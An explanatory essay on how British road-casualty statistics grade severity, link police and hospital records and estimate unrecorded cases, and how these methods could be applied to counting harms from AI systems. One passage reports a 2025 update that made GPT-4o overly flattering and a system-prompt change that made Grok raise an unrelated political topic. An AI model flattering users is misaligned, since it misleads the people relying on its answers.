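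Surrey's police adopted the list in November 2012, about half of English forces followed in late 2015 and 2016, and 33 forces were using such a list by the end of 2024. In its first analysis, the Department for Transport estimated that the switch had added between 5% and 15% to Great Britain's total of serious injuries. The increase is visible in the raw figures in the department's *Reported road casualties annual report 2019*, which rose 9%, from 22,144 serious injuries in 2015 to 24,101 in 2016.

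The effect of the new grading method varied a lot between police forces. Recorded serious injuries rose markedly in London, but the trend in Durham stayed fairly stable. Durham's police explained that they had few enough casualties to check each grade against the injury, and that their old method was already close to the new one. The size of the break in the figures therefore depended on how each force had graded injuries before, which nobody had recorded.

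### Correcting the older figures

To compare years and forces, statisticians need to know how many of the older casualties would have counted as serious under the list. The Office for National Statistics built a model for this, which the Department for Transport's *Update to severity adjustments methodology* describes. It is a logistic regression, a standard way of estimating the probability of a yes-or-no outcome. In simple form:

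log(p ÷ (1 − p)) = casualty and collision + police force + force's trend over time + effect of the list

Here p is the probability that the casualty's record says "serious", and p ÷ (1 − p) is the odds. The first term covers factors such as the type of road user, the weather and whether an officer attended. The last term applies only if the force was using the list, and statisticians estimate it from the forces that have switched to it. To correct an older record, they calculate p as if the force had switched. They then add up the probabilities instead of counting records marked "serious".

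Suppose, using invented numbers, that the list multiplies the odds of a "serious" grade by 1.35 in one police force, and that four people were injured in its area before the switch.

| Casualty | Probability under the officer's judgement | Odds | Odds × 1.35 | Probability under the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motorcyclist | 40% | 0.667 | 0.900 | 47.4% |
| Pedestrian | 25% | 0.333 | 0.450 | 31.0% |
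| Cyclist | 15% | 0.176 | 0.238 | 19.2% |
| Car passenger | 10% | 0.111 | 0.150 | 13.0% |
| Expected serious injuries | 0.90 | | | 1.11 |

The expected number of serious injuries rises by 23%, from 0.90 to 1.11. The expected number of slight injuries falls by 0.21, so the total is still four. The model can't show which of the four people was seriously hurt. That doesn't matter for a national total, but it makes the figures for a single junction almost useless.

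The Department for Transport publishes these probabilities for every non-fatal casualty since 2004, and its guidance, *Reported road casualties in Great Britain*, explains how to add them up for any group. Each record also shows whether the police force was using a list, so researchers can see how much of a total is an estimate.

### Where the correction is weak

A force that has not switched has no figures from after the change to compare with earlier ones, so the statisticians assume that the list would have the same effect there as in the median force. Durham and London show how wrong this assumption could be for any particular force. The Department for Transport accepts that comparing totals between forces is less reliable than comparing their trends.

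Police in Northamptonshire began using an injury list in January 2024. When statisticians added the new data, the model's results changed a lot for reasons they do not fully understand, so for the 2024 figures they treated the force as though it had never switched. That is a reasonable stopgap, but Northamptonshire was among the first forces to use a list outside the two main recording systems. If officers use these other lists differently, more forces may turn out to be exceptions.

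The model's design also affects the results. When statisticians first allowed each police force its own trend, their estimate of serious injuries rose by 9% for 2013 but by only 1% for 2018. This made the estimated decline between those years roughly 7 percentage points steeper, a change about as large as the effect they were trying to remove. The department says that even major changes to the model should not affect broad trends, but this example casts some doubt on that. Later updates have made much less difference. For example, adding a year of data in 2021 changed the annual national trends by less than 0.5%.

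Each update also revises the figures for earlier years. In September 2025 the Department for Transport put serious injuries in 2024 at 27,865. *Numbers killed or seriously injured in crashes in Britain on the rise* (2026), by the road safety charity Brake, gave the revised figure as 27,262 the following May. About 600 people had moved from "serious" to "slight" without anyone re-examining their cases. When the final 2025 figures came out, Highways Magazine compared them with the unrevised 2024 figure and reported that the number of people killed or seriously injured had risen by 1.5%. TRL reported the correct rise of 4%. The revisions also change the baselines of safety targets, so a road operator can move closer to or further from its target without any change on its roads.

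Wales had to choose between two versions of the model in 2026. Two of its four police forces had switched, Dyfed-Powys in May 2023 and South Wales in November 2025. According to the Welsh Government's *Chief statistician's update*, its statisticians ran the model on data from all of Great Britain and then on Welsh data alone. The Welsh version gave consistently higher estimates of serious injuries. But it relied mainly on two years of data from Dyfed-Powys, which has more rural roads than the rest of Wales, so the statisticians chose the British version. That was probably right, although it assumes that Welsh officers had graded injuries much as officers elsewhere in Britain did. Publishing both sets of estimates would show readers how much the choice affects the figures.

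Four months after Dyfed-Powys switched, Wales lowered the default speed limit on most residential streets from 30 to 20 miles per hour. The Welsh Government reported 19% more KSI casualties in 2025 than in 2022, the last full year before the new limit, a figure that opponents of the limit could easily quote. It could not say whether the increase was real. The rise of 10% between 2024 and 2025 is easier to trust, because Dyfed-Powys used the list throughout both years and South Wales adopted it only in the last two months. The Department for Transport's corrected figures show nearly the same rise, 9%. The total number of collisions does not depend on how severity is graded, and on roads with a 20 or 30 mph limit it was 22% lower in 2025 than in 2022.

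### Did serious injuries fall between 1996 and 2004?

Grading may also help to explain an older puzzle. As described earlier, serious injuries in English police records fell steeply from 1996 to 2004 while hospital admissions for road injuries did not. These are the yearly figures from Gill and colleagues, per 100,000 residents:

| Year | Police: non-fatal serious injuries | Hospital: non-fatal admissions | Hospital: stays of two days or more |
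|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 | 79.7 | 88.8 | 49.8 |
| 1997 | 76.8 | 90.5 | 50.3 |
| 1998 | 72.6 | 87.9 | 48.7 |
| 1999 | 69.0 | 89.6 | 49.1 |
| 2000 | 67.3 | 88.0 | 48.5 |
| 2001 | 65.1 | 85.7 | 47.8 |
| 2002 | 63.0 | 84.3 | 46.5 |
| 2003 | 58.8 | 88.6 | 47.5 |
| 2004 | 54.0 | 90.1 | 45.8 |

Gill and colleagues thought that fewer injuries were reaching the police. But the police figure would also have fallen if officers had heard about as many injuries as before and graded more of them as slight. Matching individual hospital and police records can distinguish these explanations, because a decline in reporting means fewer hospital patients appear in police records, while a shift in grading means more of them appear as slightly injured.

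Researchers in the west of Scotland compared police and hospital records for 1997–2005. Police had no record of 45% of the people admitted to hospital after road crashes, but patients from the earlier years were more likely to be missing than those from the later ones. The number of people police recorded as killed or seriously injured fell by 38%, while the number of hospital patients they recorded as slightly injured rose by 4%, the only category to grow. The researchers concluded that a general decline in completeness was unlikely and that officers may have become more willing to record injuries as "slight".

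The evidence for England is weaker. Among the hospital patients whom the Department for Transport matched to police records, the share that police graded "serious" fell from 60% in 1999 to 57% in 2004. If nothing else had changed, that would have cut the police count by 5%, but the count per head fell by 22% over those years. So a change in how police graded hospital patients explains at most a quarter of the English fall. Police grading may have changed more for people whom hospitals treated and sent home, but the matched records do not include them.

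Hospital figures are also an inconsistent measure, because hospitals change whom they admit. In the table, English admissions fell by 5% up to 2002 and then rose by 7% in two years. Transport Scotland's *Reported Road Casualties Scotland 2010* says that short stays in English hospitals were increasing quickly at the time, and not only after road accidents. It also describes a new computer system in 2002/03 that allowed 14 diagnosis codes per patient instead of seven. The code for the cause of an injury always came last, so for some badly hurt patients the old system had no room to record that they had been in a road accident. The rise after 2002 may therefore have had little to do with any change in road injuries.

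But this objection is only partly right, because stays of two days or more, which depend less on a hospital's habits, still fell far less than the police figure. Scotland did not have the new computer system. According to the Transport Scotland analysis, if same-day stays there had fallen as fast as longer ones between 1996–97 and 2005–06, hospital admissions would have fallen by 19–20% instead of about 15%. Police KSI figures fell by 33%.

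Most of the Scottish gap came from people in cars. The police figure for them fell from 99% of hospital admissions in 1998 to 75% in 2005, while the figure for cyclists stayed at around 30%. A change in how officers graded injuries could explain the fall, since whiplash is common among car occupants and officers are particularly bad at grading neck injuries. Nobody seems to have tested that explanation directly.

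Changed grading is therefore the best explanation for Scotland, but the question remains open for England. Serious injuries that didn't need hospital admission, such as simple fractures, may have become rarer, and Britain's statistics authority later accepted that the fall in serious casualties was probably real. If police had been recording injuries from a list in 1996, researchers could have compared the number of broken legs in the two sources and settled much of the argument.

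### How AI schemes grade severity

Most AI schemes resemble the older police method. The OECD distinguishes an incident, a "serious" incident and a "disaster", which is a serious incident that may overwhelm a community's ability to cope. A death always makes an incident serious. Non-fatal harm to health does so only if it is "serious harm", and the person filling in the form has to decide what "serious" means. The EU's AI Act uses nearly the same words.

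Under the EU's version, the company is also the first to judge how serious an incident was. It has the incentive described earlier to play the incident down, whereas a police officer gains little by recording a broken arm as a slight injury.

California's law sets numerical thresholds for catastrophic risks. Anyone can check whether a harm meets them, but they are so high that nearly every AI harm so far would fall below them. A national statistic needs most of its grades between minor inconvenience and death, the range where these schemes are least useful.

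### Harms with observable facts

For many AI harms, a form could collect facts and a published rule could then determine the grade, as with the police list. The rules in this table are illustrations, which a statistical office would need to test with victims and professionals.

| Harm | Facts to record | Possible rule for "serious" |
|---|---|---|
| Illness or injury | Diagnosis, treatment, nights in hospital | Any fracture, or any condition that needed emergency treatment |
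| Fraud | Amount lost, amount refunded, monthly income | A net loss of more than two weeks' income |
| Benefits wrongly stopped | Days without payment, rent or bills missed | 28 days without payment, or an eviction notice |
| Wrongful arrest | Hours in custody, any charge, any job lost | A night in a cell |

The form should record the victim's income because a £300 loss might be a week's income for a pensioner but minor for a banker. A fixed threshold in pounds would also class more frauds as serious over time, as inflation raised the sums lost.

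The hospital row needs the diagnosis as well as the number of nights. The case of the woman with bipolar disorder who spent a month in hospital would count as serious under almost any rule. But if hospitals began treating more people like her at home, a rule based on nights alone would make AI harm appear milder. The Department for Transport notes a European proposal to track serious road injuries using a medical score for the patient's worst injury, because length of stay depends more on hospital practice.

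The facts about a harm also need to be recorded at a set time, because they can change. A fraud victim may get a refund after two months, and a patient may relapse after three. Road statistics handle this by counting a death only if it occurs within 30 days of the crash. AI harm statistics could record the facts at a fixed point, perhaps six months after the harm, and publish earlier figures as provisional.

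### Harms that resist grading

Dependency is much harder to grade. A company can measure exactly how long a teenager talks to an AI companion, but four hours a day could be harmless for one teenager and seriously harmful for another. Missed school, lost friends and failed attempts to stop are better evidence, and a clinician could use a questionnaire to turn them into a score. Somebody would still have to choose the score at which dependency counts as serious, and a small change in that cut-off could double the number of serious cases.

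Discrimination is also hard to grade one person at a time. If biased software rejects a woman's job application, her observable loss is one interview, which she might not have got anyway, so a severity grade would make the harm look trivial. The wrong is the unequal treatment, which becomes visible only when someone compares hundreds of applicants. Statistics would be more informative if they reported how many people the software assessed unfairly and what those people stood to lose, such as a job, a loan or their liberty, instead of grading each person's harm.

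For dependency and discrimination, the form should allow "not graded". If staff had to choose a grade, they would probably put most such cases under "slight". The total for serious AI harm would then consist almost entirely of injuries and financial losses, and readers might conclude that dependency and discrimination did little damage. The ungraded cases should appear beside the serious ones in the same table, so that a large number of them would be hard to miss.

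### Keeping the facts and overlapping the methods

A statistical office should store the facts behind each grade, because it will want to change its rules. Until 2020, the main police system for recording British road casualties took account of whether a casualty had gone into hospital as well as the injuries on the list. When the department dropped the hospital rule, it regraded cases in that system back to 2012, because the injuries were on file. Some casualties moved from serious to slight, and the department could identify exactly which ones. For records from before the list, only the officer's grade survives, so statisticians have to rely on the model.

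The same would hold for fraud. If an office had stored only "serious" or "slight" and then lowered its threshold for "serious" from a loss of two weeks' income to a loss of one week's, it would have to guess how many old cases now qualified. If it had stored the amounts lost and the victims' incomes, it could recalculate the whole series. Income and diagnosis are sensitive, so storing them creates a privacy risk, but the office can restrict access to them and publish only the grades.

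Stored facts do not help when the questions change, for example when a form first asks about treatment. The office then needs an overlap period in which staff grade the same cases both ways. Suppose a police force had done this with 1,000 casualties. Officers might have judged 150 serious, while the list put 190 in that grade, moving 45 people up and 5 down. The force would know, without using the median from other forces, that its recorded number of serious casualties was about to rise by 27%. Different people should apply the two methods, or the officer should give a judgement before seeing the list, because someone who has just ticked "fractured arm" is unlikely to call the injury slight.

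Each organisation that supplies data needs its own overlap period, as Durham and London show. A new form might barely change the figures from a hospital that already asks patients about chatbots, but it might double the number of serious cases recorded by an AI company that had let its complaints staff judge severity.

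## Linking records held by different bodies

Police records show how a collision happened, and hospital records show how badly someone was hurt. To combine them, or to check whether the police knew about a particular patient, researchers need record linkage, which means finding the records in two datasets that describe the same person or event. British police and hospitals share no reference number for casualties, so researchers have to match records using details such as age, sex and the time of the crash, any of which may be wrong or missing.

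### Rules and weights

In rule-based linkage, researchers decide in advance how closely two records must agree to count as a match. They might accept a pair if the date and sex agree exactly and the locations are less than two miles apart. Rules are easy to explain and check, but one wrong detail can exclude a true match, however well everything else agrees.

Probabilistic linkage allows for such errors. Its usual form, named after the statisticians Ivan Fellegi and Alan Sunter, gives each detail a weight. The weight depends on m, the probability that the detail agrees when both records describe the same person, and u, the probability that it agrees when they describe different people.

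weight if the detail agrees = log₂(m ÷ u)

weight if it disagrees = log₂((1 − m) ÷ (1 − u))

A missing detail gets a weight of zero. Researchers add up the weights and accept the pair if the total is high enough.

The Department for Transport's *Linking STATS19 and TARN* (2022) gives measured values of m. TARN, the Trauma Audit and Research Network, is a registry of badly injured hospital patients. The department collected 945 pairs of police and registry records that were almost certainly true matches, because the date and the patient's home postcode agreed and the descriptions fitted. It then counted how often the other details agreed.

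The table uses those values to score an invented pair of records from the same day. The u for sex is based on the police data, in which 60% of casualties are male. The other values of u are invented.

| Detail | Registry | Police | m | u | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | Male | Male | 0.994 | 0.60 | +0.7 |
| Age, within 1 year | 34 | 35 | 0.981 | 0.05 | +4.3 |
| Place, within 2 miles | Postcode recorded | 0.8 miles away | 0.966 | 0.002 | +8.9 |
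| Time, within 60 minutes | 17:30 | 19:10 | 0.969 | 0.10 | −4.9 |
| Type of road user | Cyclist | Cyclist | 0.958 | 0.10 | +3.3 |
| Police grade is killed or serious | – | Serious | 0.889 | 0.20 | +2.2 |
| Total | | | | | +14.5 |

A total of 14.5 means that this pattern is about 23,000 times (2^14.5) as likely if the records describe one man as if they describe two, assuming the details are independent. But there are many wrong candidates, because British police record about 350 casualties a day. If the patient has an even chance of being in the police data, the odds before comparing details are about 700 to 1 against a given record from that day being his. The weights shift the odds to about 33 to 1 in favour. If the hospital had not recorded where he crashed, the total would be only 5.6, and the odds would be about 15 to 1 against.

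A rule that required the times to agree within an hour would have rejected this pair. But probabilistic linkage also requires judgement in choosing the cut-off. A higher cut-off lets in fewer false matches but misses more true ones. When the department tested its cut-offs on the 945 known pairs, it linked 504 of the 535 patients whose crash location was on file, with one mistake. Of the 410 patients with no location, it linked 315, and 18 of those links were wrong.

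The department then tried the method on 2,661 registry patients in the East of England. It linked 62% of those whose records gave a location and 24% of those whose records did not. Most of the difference probably came from gaps in the hospitals' paperwork, since there is little reason to think that the police had heard about a much smaller share of the second group.

### How a low linkage rate can mislead

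It is tempting to read the share of patients that researchers link as the share that the police recorded. But if false links are rare, the linkage rate depends on three things:

share linked ≈ share within scope × reporting rate × share of true matches found

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 hospital patients, 800 had accidents that belong in STATS19. The police recorded 560 of those accidents (70%), and researchers linked 476 of the 560 police records (85%) to the patients' hospital records. The police therefore missed 30% of the cases they should have recorded, but they appear to have missed more than half because only 48% of the 1,000 patients were linked.

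Differences in scope and errors in linking both affect the share of records that match. In its earlier comparison of police records with hospital admissions for 1999–2009, the Department for Transport linked 32% of the hospital records. Among patients whose accidents were within the scope of STATS19, the share was 41%. The department estimated that about 3% of its links were false and that it had missed up to 20% of the genuine matches. If it missed the full 20%, correcting for both errors raises the 41% to about 50%.

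Missed links can also distort trends. Linkage between police and hospital records improved as police recorded more casualties' postcodes, so the share of patients linked to a police record would probably have risen even if police had recorded the same share of patients every year. Missed links also inflate estimates of harms that appear in no source, because statisticians base those estimates on the overlap between lists.

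Interpreting a low match rate requires reading the unlinked records. In the East of England, 499 patients with a known crash location had no match. About 70 had been injured off the road or at work, and another 40 to 50 probably had a matching record that the linkage missed. About 180 had crashed without a motor vehicle involved, mostly by falling off bicycles, and police are known to record such falls badly. The department could not explain the remaining 200 or so.

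### Ambulance patients in South West England

A later study shows how much a better method can change the result. The Department for Transport's *Linking police and health data on road collisions* (2025) used records from helicopter and rapid-response crews in South West England, who give advanced care at the scene. Their patients tend to be more seriously hurt than most. After removing records without a location, age or sex, the study had 1,150 patients from 2019–2022.

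The researchers used rules to match patients to police casualties, without names or home postcodes. For each patient, they listed the police casualties with the same date and sex, then kept those within 2 miles and 120 minutes whose age differed by no more than 5 years. If several remained, they chose the closest.

This produced 379 links. But the crews had also treated people who crashed off the road or fell ill at the wheel, so the researchers read the descriptions and judged that 762 patients were probably within the scope of STATS19. They had linked 367 of these, or 48%. The linkage rate was 59% for cyclists who had collided with someone else and 5% for cyclists in single-vehicle crashes.

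The researchers checked for both false links and missed ones. Only three of the 379 links looked wrong, though another 31 had too little detail to judge. They also searched by hand for matches to 30 of the unlinked patients, and concluded that perhaps 5–10% of the unlinked group had a match they had missed. One problem was that the ambulance service seems to have kept its clocks on Greenwich Mean Time all year, so its summer times were an hour out, which used up half of the two-hour limit. Still, if 10% of the unlinked patients within scope had a match, the linkage rate would rise only from 48% to 53%.

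In November 2025 the Department for Transport published an update with a better method and a higher linkage rate. *PRANA* (Martin, 2026), an article from TRL, a partner in the project, puts the rate at around 70%. Presumably this is the updated figure and covers only patients within scope, since 70% of all 1,150 would be 805 people, more than the 762 judged to be in scope.

If so, the share of badly injured people apparently missing from the police data fell from 52% to 30% in two months, although the police had recorded no more casualties. The check on 30 patients had not pointed to such a large change. The sample was small, and a person searching by hand can miss a true match for the same reasons as a computer, such as a wrong date. The finding about cyclists seems to hold, because Martin still reports noticeably lower rates for them and for single-vehicle collisions.

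### Who else was in the crash

The Department for Transport's *Serious e-scooter casualties* (2023) applied probabilistic linkage to trauma registry patients in England from January 2020 to June 2022. The registry covers people with certain injuries who stay in hospital for at least three nights, need a high-dependency unit or die there. The department linked a third of the e-scooter riders, about a quarter of the cyclists and over half of the motorcyclists. Splitting each group by whether anyone else was involved gives a different picture:

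| Patients | Number | All linked | Linked, another party involved | Linked, nobody else involved | Share with nobody else involved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E-scooter riders | 428 | 33% | 65% | 15% | 64% |
| Cyclists | 6,785 | 26% | 63% | 9% | 69% |
| Motorcyclists | 5,996 | 56% | 58% | 46% | 19% |

When another vehicle or a pedestrian was involved, the three rates were similar, and the motorcyclists' was the lowest. Cyclists had a low overall rate mainly because most of them had crashed alone. If they had crashed alone only as often as motorcyclists did, the department would have linked about 53% of them. The study therefore does not support the suspicion that riders of illegal e-scooters are especially good at avoiding the police, at least when their injuries are this bad.

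Linkage rates also varied with location details. The department linked half of the patients with a postcode for the crash and 32% of those without. It linked half of the people injured on a road but only 5% of those injured in a "public area", many of whom were probably in places such as parks, which STATS19 does not cover. It linked only 9% of the people injured on a pavement, which is harder to explain because pavements beside public roads are within scope.

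Police had also graded 11% of the linked survivors as slightly injured, although everyone in the registry was badly hurt.

### Deaths and late inquests

Linking deaths ought to be easier, because police forces give the Department for Transport the names of people killed. The department's *Linking STATS19 fatalities and ONS death registration data* (2025) compared police records for England and Wales with registered deaths in five stages. It began with people whose first name, surname and age matched exactly. It then allowed for small differences in spelling and age, for names in a different order, and for larger differences in spelling where the age matched exactly. Finally, where the police had supplied no name, it used age, sex and a death within three days of the crash.

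Linking police records to death registrations for 2021 matched 1,026 deaths but left 446 police records and 338 registrations unmatched, even though police are supposed to record road deaths almost perfectly. The Office for National Statistics looked up 40 of the 446 and found that most were waiting for an inquest to finish, so their registrations did not yet give a cause of death. Ten had another cause, such as assault, Covid-19 or a circulatory disease.

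Many of the unlinked death registrations also had explanations other than police under-reporting. The cause codes of 73, such as those for people hit by trains, put them outside the scope of STATS19. The researchers reviewed 156 of the others and thought that 29 might belong in the police record and 35 did not. They could not tell for the remaining 92. The department's conclusion that police capture most road deaths is probably right, but it depends on how many of those 92 belonged in the police record.

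The share of police-recorded deaths with a match fell from 70% in 2021 to 47% in 2023. Many of the 2023 deaths were missing from the registration data, probably because inquests had delayed their registration, so the fall does not mean that the police became worse at recording deaths.

Linking the records also showed that about 3% of the deaths in the police figures for 2021 were suicides, which the definition excludes. The coroners' conclusions had arrived after the department finalised its figures, which it does not revise afterwards.

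### Which AI records to join, and by what

None of these British linkages includes a record of AI use. They cannot show whether a company or a researcher elsewhere has joined AI records to health or death data, so what follows is a proposal based on the road studies. It involves six kinds of record:

| Record | What it adds | Details to match on | What it usually lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI company's log | The conversation, its time and the model version | Email address or phone number | What happened to the user |
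| Incident report | The company's account of the fault | Report number, date, product | The victim's identity |
| Hospital record | Diagnosis and treatment | Name, date of birth, NHS number, phone number | Any mention of AI |
| Coroner's file and death registration | Cause of death | Name, age, date and place of death | The model version |
| Police record | Statements, and sometimes a phone or computer | Name, time and place | The medical outcome |
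| Fraud report | The sum lost and the method | Victim's name, the fraudster's phone number or bank account | Proof that a voice was computer-made |

Hospitals, coroners and police can match their records by name and date of birth. An AI company may know neither, since a user can open an account with a nickname and an email address. Contact details are therefore the best available way to link the company's log to the hospital record, but neither organisation should simply hand over a list of email addresses.

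The two organisations could instead each run their list through a hash function, which turns an email address or phone number into a string of characters. The same input always gives the same string, so the linking team can compare strings without seeing the addresses or numbers. Hashing alone is weak protection for phone numbers, because there are at most a billion British mobile numbers and a computer can hash them all to find a match. The two organisations therefore need to add a secret key that the linking team does not have.

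Hashing also prevents approximate matching. The death registration study could match "Steven" with "Stephen", but two slightly different email addresses produce completely different hashes. If the company and the hospital had the same phone number for 70% of the people in both datasets, and two different people shared a number once in a million pairs, agreement would have a weight of +19.4 and disagreement a weight of −1.7. A matching hash is therefore nearly conclusive, but a failed match is weak evidence that the records belong to different people, because people change their numbers or give the hospital a relative's.

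Time is less useful for linking records of AI harms than of road crashes. The police and the ambulance service record times for the same crash that agree to within about an hour, but a conversation with an AI system may take place weeks before the harm it contributes to.

The model version can show whether many people met the same fault, though it does not help to identify a person. The product's name is not enough. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) describes an April 2025 update that made OpenAI's GPT-4o overly flattering, and a change the next month to the system prompt of xAI's chatbot Grok, after which it began raising an unrelated political topic. A system prompt is the standing instructions that a developer gives a model. Users would have seen the same product name before and after each change, so the log should record the exact model and the version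 of its instructions.

Some victims will not be in the company's log. If a criminal clones a voice to rob a pensioner, the account belongs to the criminal, and the pensioner may never have used the product. The linking team would have to match records by event rather than by victim, perhaps using a recording of the call or the phone number it came from. If the criminal cloned the voice on their own computer, there may be no company log.

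A shared reference number would avoid much of this work. The Department for Transport says that police and health services could link their records more reliably if they exchanged incident numbers, though it regards this as a longer-term ambition. AI regulators could require it from the start. When a company opened an incident, it would give the victim, the hospital or the coroner a number to put on their own records. Statisticians could also use the number to avoid counting the same death in both the company's report and the coroner's file.

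### Who should hold the join

A statistical team inside a secure environment that already holds health data is better placed to link the records than an AI company or a regulator that can fine companies. An AI company should not do the linking, because it would learn about its users' illnesses and have an interest in finding few matches. The regulator is not ideal either, given the fears about liability described earlier.

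The ambulance study offers a model. It took place in the NHS Wessex Secure Data Environment, which hosts a registry run by the Pre-hospital Research and Audit Network (PRANA). PRANA staff removed the patients' personal identifiers, and the transport department's analysts then worked on the data inside the environment. The project needed support from the Health Research Authority and NHS England. HDR UK's *LPHD*, an entry in a public catalogue of health data projects, gives the project's purpose and latest approval date, so outsiders can at least see that the project exists.

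HDR UK's *TARN UHS Linked to STATS19* describes another dataset from the same registry, which links police records to trauma patients at University Hospital Southampton. The dataset keeps every proposed pair, along with the probability that it is a true match and scores for how well the details agree. This is a good practice to copy because researchers can repeat an analysis with a stricter or looser cut-off and see whether the answer changes, which they can't do with a file of only the accepted links.

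The RAC Foundation's *Road safety set to be improved by cross-department data sharing pilot* (2025) reports that senior officials from the health and transport departments and the statistics regulator backed building on PRANA to create a single linked dataset. According to its abstract, the National Road Safety Conference's 2026 talk *PRANA* will include early findings from linking police records to hospital admissions nationally.

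For AI, the work could go in four steps:

1. The company and the health service each send the linking team hashed contact details with a random reference for each person, but no conversations or diagnoses.
2. The linking team pairs the references and gives the list of pairs to the secure environment.
3. The company and the health service send the environment the facts that analysts need, labelled only with the references.
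4. Analysts work inside the environment, and staff check every table before it leaves.

If the environment's request in the third step covered only accounts that matched a hospital patient, the company would learn which of its users had been in hospital. To prevent this, the company would have to supply the same information about many other accounts as well, so protecting the patients would mean moving more people's data.

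Removing names does not make linked records anonymous. The ambulance study linked records using only place, time, age and sex, and its researchers believe that 98–99% of the links were correct. Anyone who found those four details in a newspaper could match a record to a person in the same way. An unusual death after a conversation with a chatbot is the kind of event that newspapers report, so analysts should not be able to take individual records out of the environment or publish very small counts for a particular town and month.

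### Consent, and logs that no longer exist

People tell chatbots things they would not tell a doctor, including things about other people, so a patient should normally have to agree before anyone reads the conversations. Most of the statistical work does not need the text. The dates of use, the model version and any safety flags would be enough to look for patterns, and a law could permit their use under strict controls, as it does for death registrations.

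Asking for consent can bias the statistics, because people who agree may differ from those who refuse. Someone who is ashamed of what they told a chatbot is more likely to refuse, and may also be more likely to have come to harm. The statistics should therefore include the number of refusals. For people who have died, a relative or the coroner would have to decide whether to consent, and a company based abroad may be slow to respond to either.

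Many logs will be unavailable regardless of the law, because the user ran the model on a laptop or the company encrypted the conversation and cannot decrypt it. Others will have been deleted before anyone requests them. Suppose two companies' chatbots each contribute to 100 hospital admissions a year. One company deletes its logs after 30 days and the other keeps them for a year. If statisticians link the records six months after each admission, they will find about 100 cases for the second company and none for the first, so the first will look much safer.

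Ezell and colleagues argue that developers should retain information about incidents, including logs of an AI system's activity and details of any tools it used, such as a web browser, and make it available to investigators on request. To link records for statistics, a company could delete the conversation and keep only a line with the hashed account, the time, the model version and any safety flag. The published tables should also separate "log deleted" and "log encrypted" from "no AI use found".

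Health records often miss AI use because doctors rarely ask about it. Linking them to AI companies' logs fills this gap, but it also picks up AI use that had nothing to do with the injury. If 40% of adults use a chatbot in a given month, roughly 40% of people with a broken leg will have used one in the month before they broke it.

Analysts can look for a possible link by comparing patients' conversations just before admission with their earlier ones. Suppose 1,000 linked patients took a dangerous combination of medicines. In the week before they went into hospital, 60 of them had a conversation with an AI system about medicines, compared with 20 in a week two months earlier. The increase is worth investigating, but it doesn't prove that the conversations caused harm, because the patients may already have been ill, and people who feel ill ask more questions about medicines. Someone would still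 need to read a sample of the conversations, with consent, and judge whether the answers were wrong.

### One death in six records

In an invented case, a 58-year-old man in England takes a blood thinner. On 3 June he asks a chatbot whether he can also take an anti-inflammatory painkiller for his back, and it tells him he can. Together, the two drugs can cause serious bleeding. He goes into hospital on 9 June and dies the next day.

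| Date | Record | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| 3 June | Company log | The question and answer at 20:40, the model version, and the email address on his account |
| 9–10 June | Hospital record | Internal bleeding, both drugs, his name and his mobile number, but nothing about a chatbot |
| 12 June | Coroner's file | His name, his age and the hospital's findings |
| 20 July | Complaint to the company | His daughter's message, with his name, his email address and a screenshot that shows 21:40 |
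| August | Company's incident report | "Wrong medical advice", with no name |
| The next March | Death registration | Bleeding caused by medicines |

The police and the fraud service have no record, because nobody suspects a crime.

The linking team cannot link the hospital record to the log directly. The hospital has the patient's mobile number and the company has his email address, so there are no hashes to compare. His daughter's complaint makes the link possible because it contains both his name and the email address on his account. The times differ by an hour because the company's log uses universal time and his phone showed British Summer Time. A rule that required the times to agree within ten minutes would reject the right conversation.

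If the company deletes its logs after 30 days, the conversation is gone by 3 July, more than two weeks before the daughter writes. The screenshot still shows what the chatbot told him, but the company can no longer tell which version of the model answered, or easily check whether other people taking blood thinners received the same advice.

If the statistical office publishes its yearly count of AI-related deaths in January, this death will be missing, because the inquest does not finish until March. The office would then have to add it to the previous year's total, whereas the suicides in the road figures are not removed. If the daughter had never looked at her father's phone, his death would have appeared only in the statistics on bleeding caused by medicines.

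## Estimating the harms that no source records

When researchers link two lists of injuries, they learn which injuries are on both and which are on only one. Other injuries are on neither list, and researchers cannot find them by improving the matching. Statisticians can sometimes estimate how many there are with capture-recapture, a method biologists use to count animals they cannot see all at once, such as fish in a pond.

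### From two lists to a total

Suppose the police in a county record 600 road casualties in a year, the hospitals record 400, and 200 people are on both lists. The police therefore know about half of the hospital patients. If they are just as likely to know about any other casualty, they know about half of all casualties, so their 600 records imply a total of 1,200. As a formula:

N = n₁ × n₂ ÷ m

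Here n₁ and n₂ are the lengths of the two lists, m is the number of people on both, and N is the estimated total. The lists contain 800 different people (600 + 400 − 200), which leaves about 400 on neither.

With short lists this formula tends to give too high a total, and it gives no answer at all if nobody is on both. Chapman's version corrects for this:

N = (n₁ + 1) × (n₂ + 1) ÷ (m + 1) − 1

Chapman's formula barely changes the county estimate, which becomes 1,198. But if the lists had 11 and 7 people, with one person on both, the simple formula would give 77 and Chapman's would give 47. Neither figure would be very reliable, since a second match would reduce them to 39 and 31.

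For the county, the usual 95% interval runs from about 1,100 to 1,290. This interval allows only for chance. It assumes that every casualty could have appeared on either list (a "closed" population), that researchers matched the records correctly, that being on one list does not affect the chance of being on the other, and that everyone has the same chance of being on a given list. In the table, these assumptions fail one at a time, while the true total stays at 1,200.

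| What goes wrong | Police | Hospital | Both | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 600 | 400 | 200 | 1,200 |
| The hospital list includes 100 people who crashed off the road, where police do not record injuries | 600 | 500 | 200 | 1,500 |
| Researchers miss 10% of the true matches | 600 | 400 | 180 | 1,333 |
| Hospital staff tell the police about 100 patients they would otherwise have missed | 700 | 400 | 300 | 933 |
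| Some casualties are likelier than others to be on both lists | 600 | 400 | 260 | 923 |

All four errors push the estimate outside the 95% interval. The fourth row is especially awkward because the estimate got worse even though the police record improved.

Statisticians can show how much depends on independence by choosing a value for θ, the factor by which being on one list multiplies a person's odds of being on the other:

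number on neither list = θ × (police only × hospital only) ÷ both

If θ = 1, the lists are independent and the county has 400 × 200 ÷ 200 = 400 casualties missing from both lists. If θ = 2, it has 800, and if θ = 0.5, it has 200. The two lists can't be used to tell which value is right, so a statistical office should publish estimates for several values of θ alongside the main one.

### Grouping the cases

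The last row of the table comes from mixing two kinds of casualty:

| | True total | Police | Hospital | Both | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hit by a motor vehicle | 600 | 480 | 300 | 240 | 600 |
| Fell without anyone else involved | 600 | 120 | 100 | 20 | 600 |
| Everyone together | 1,200 | 600 | 400 | 260 | 923 |

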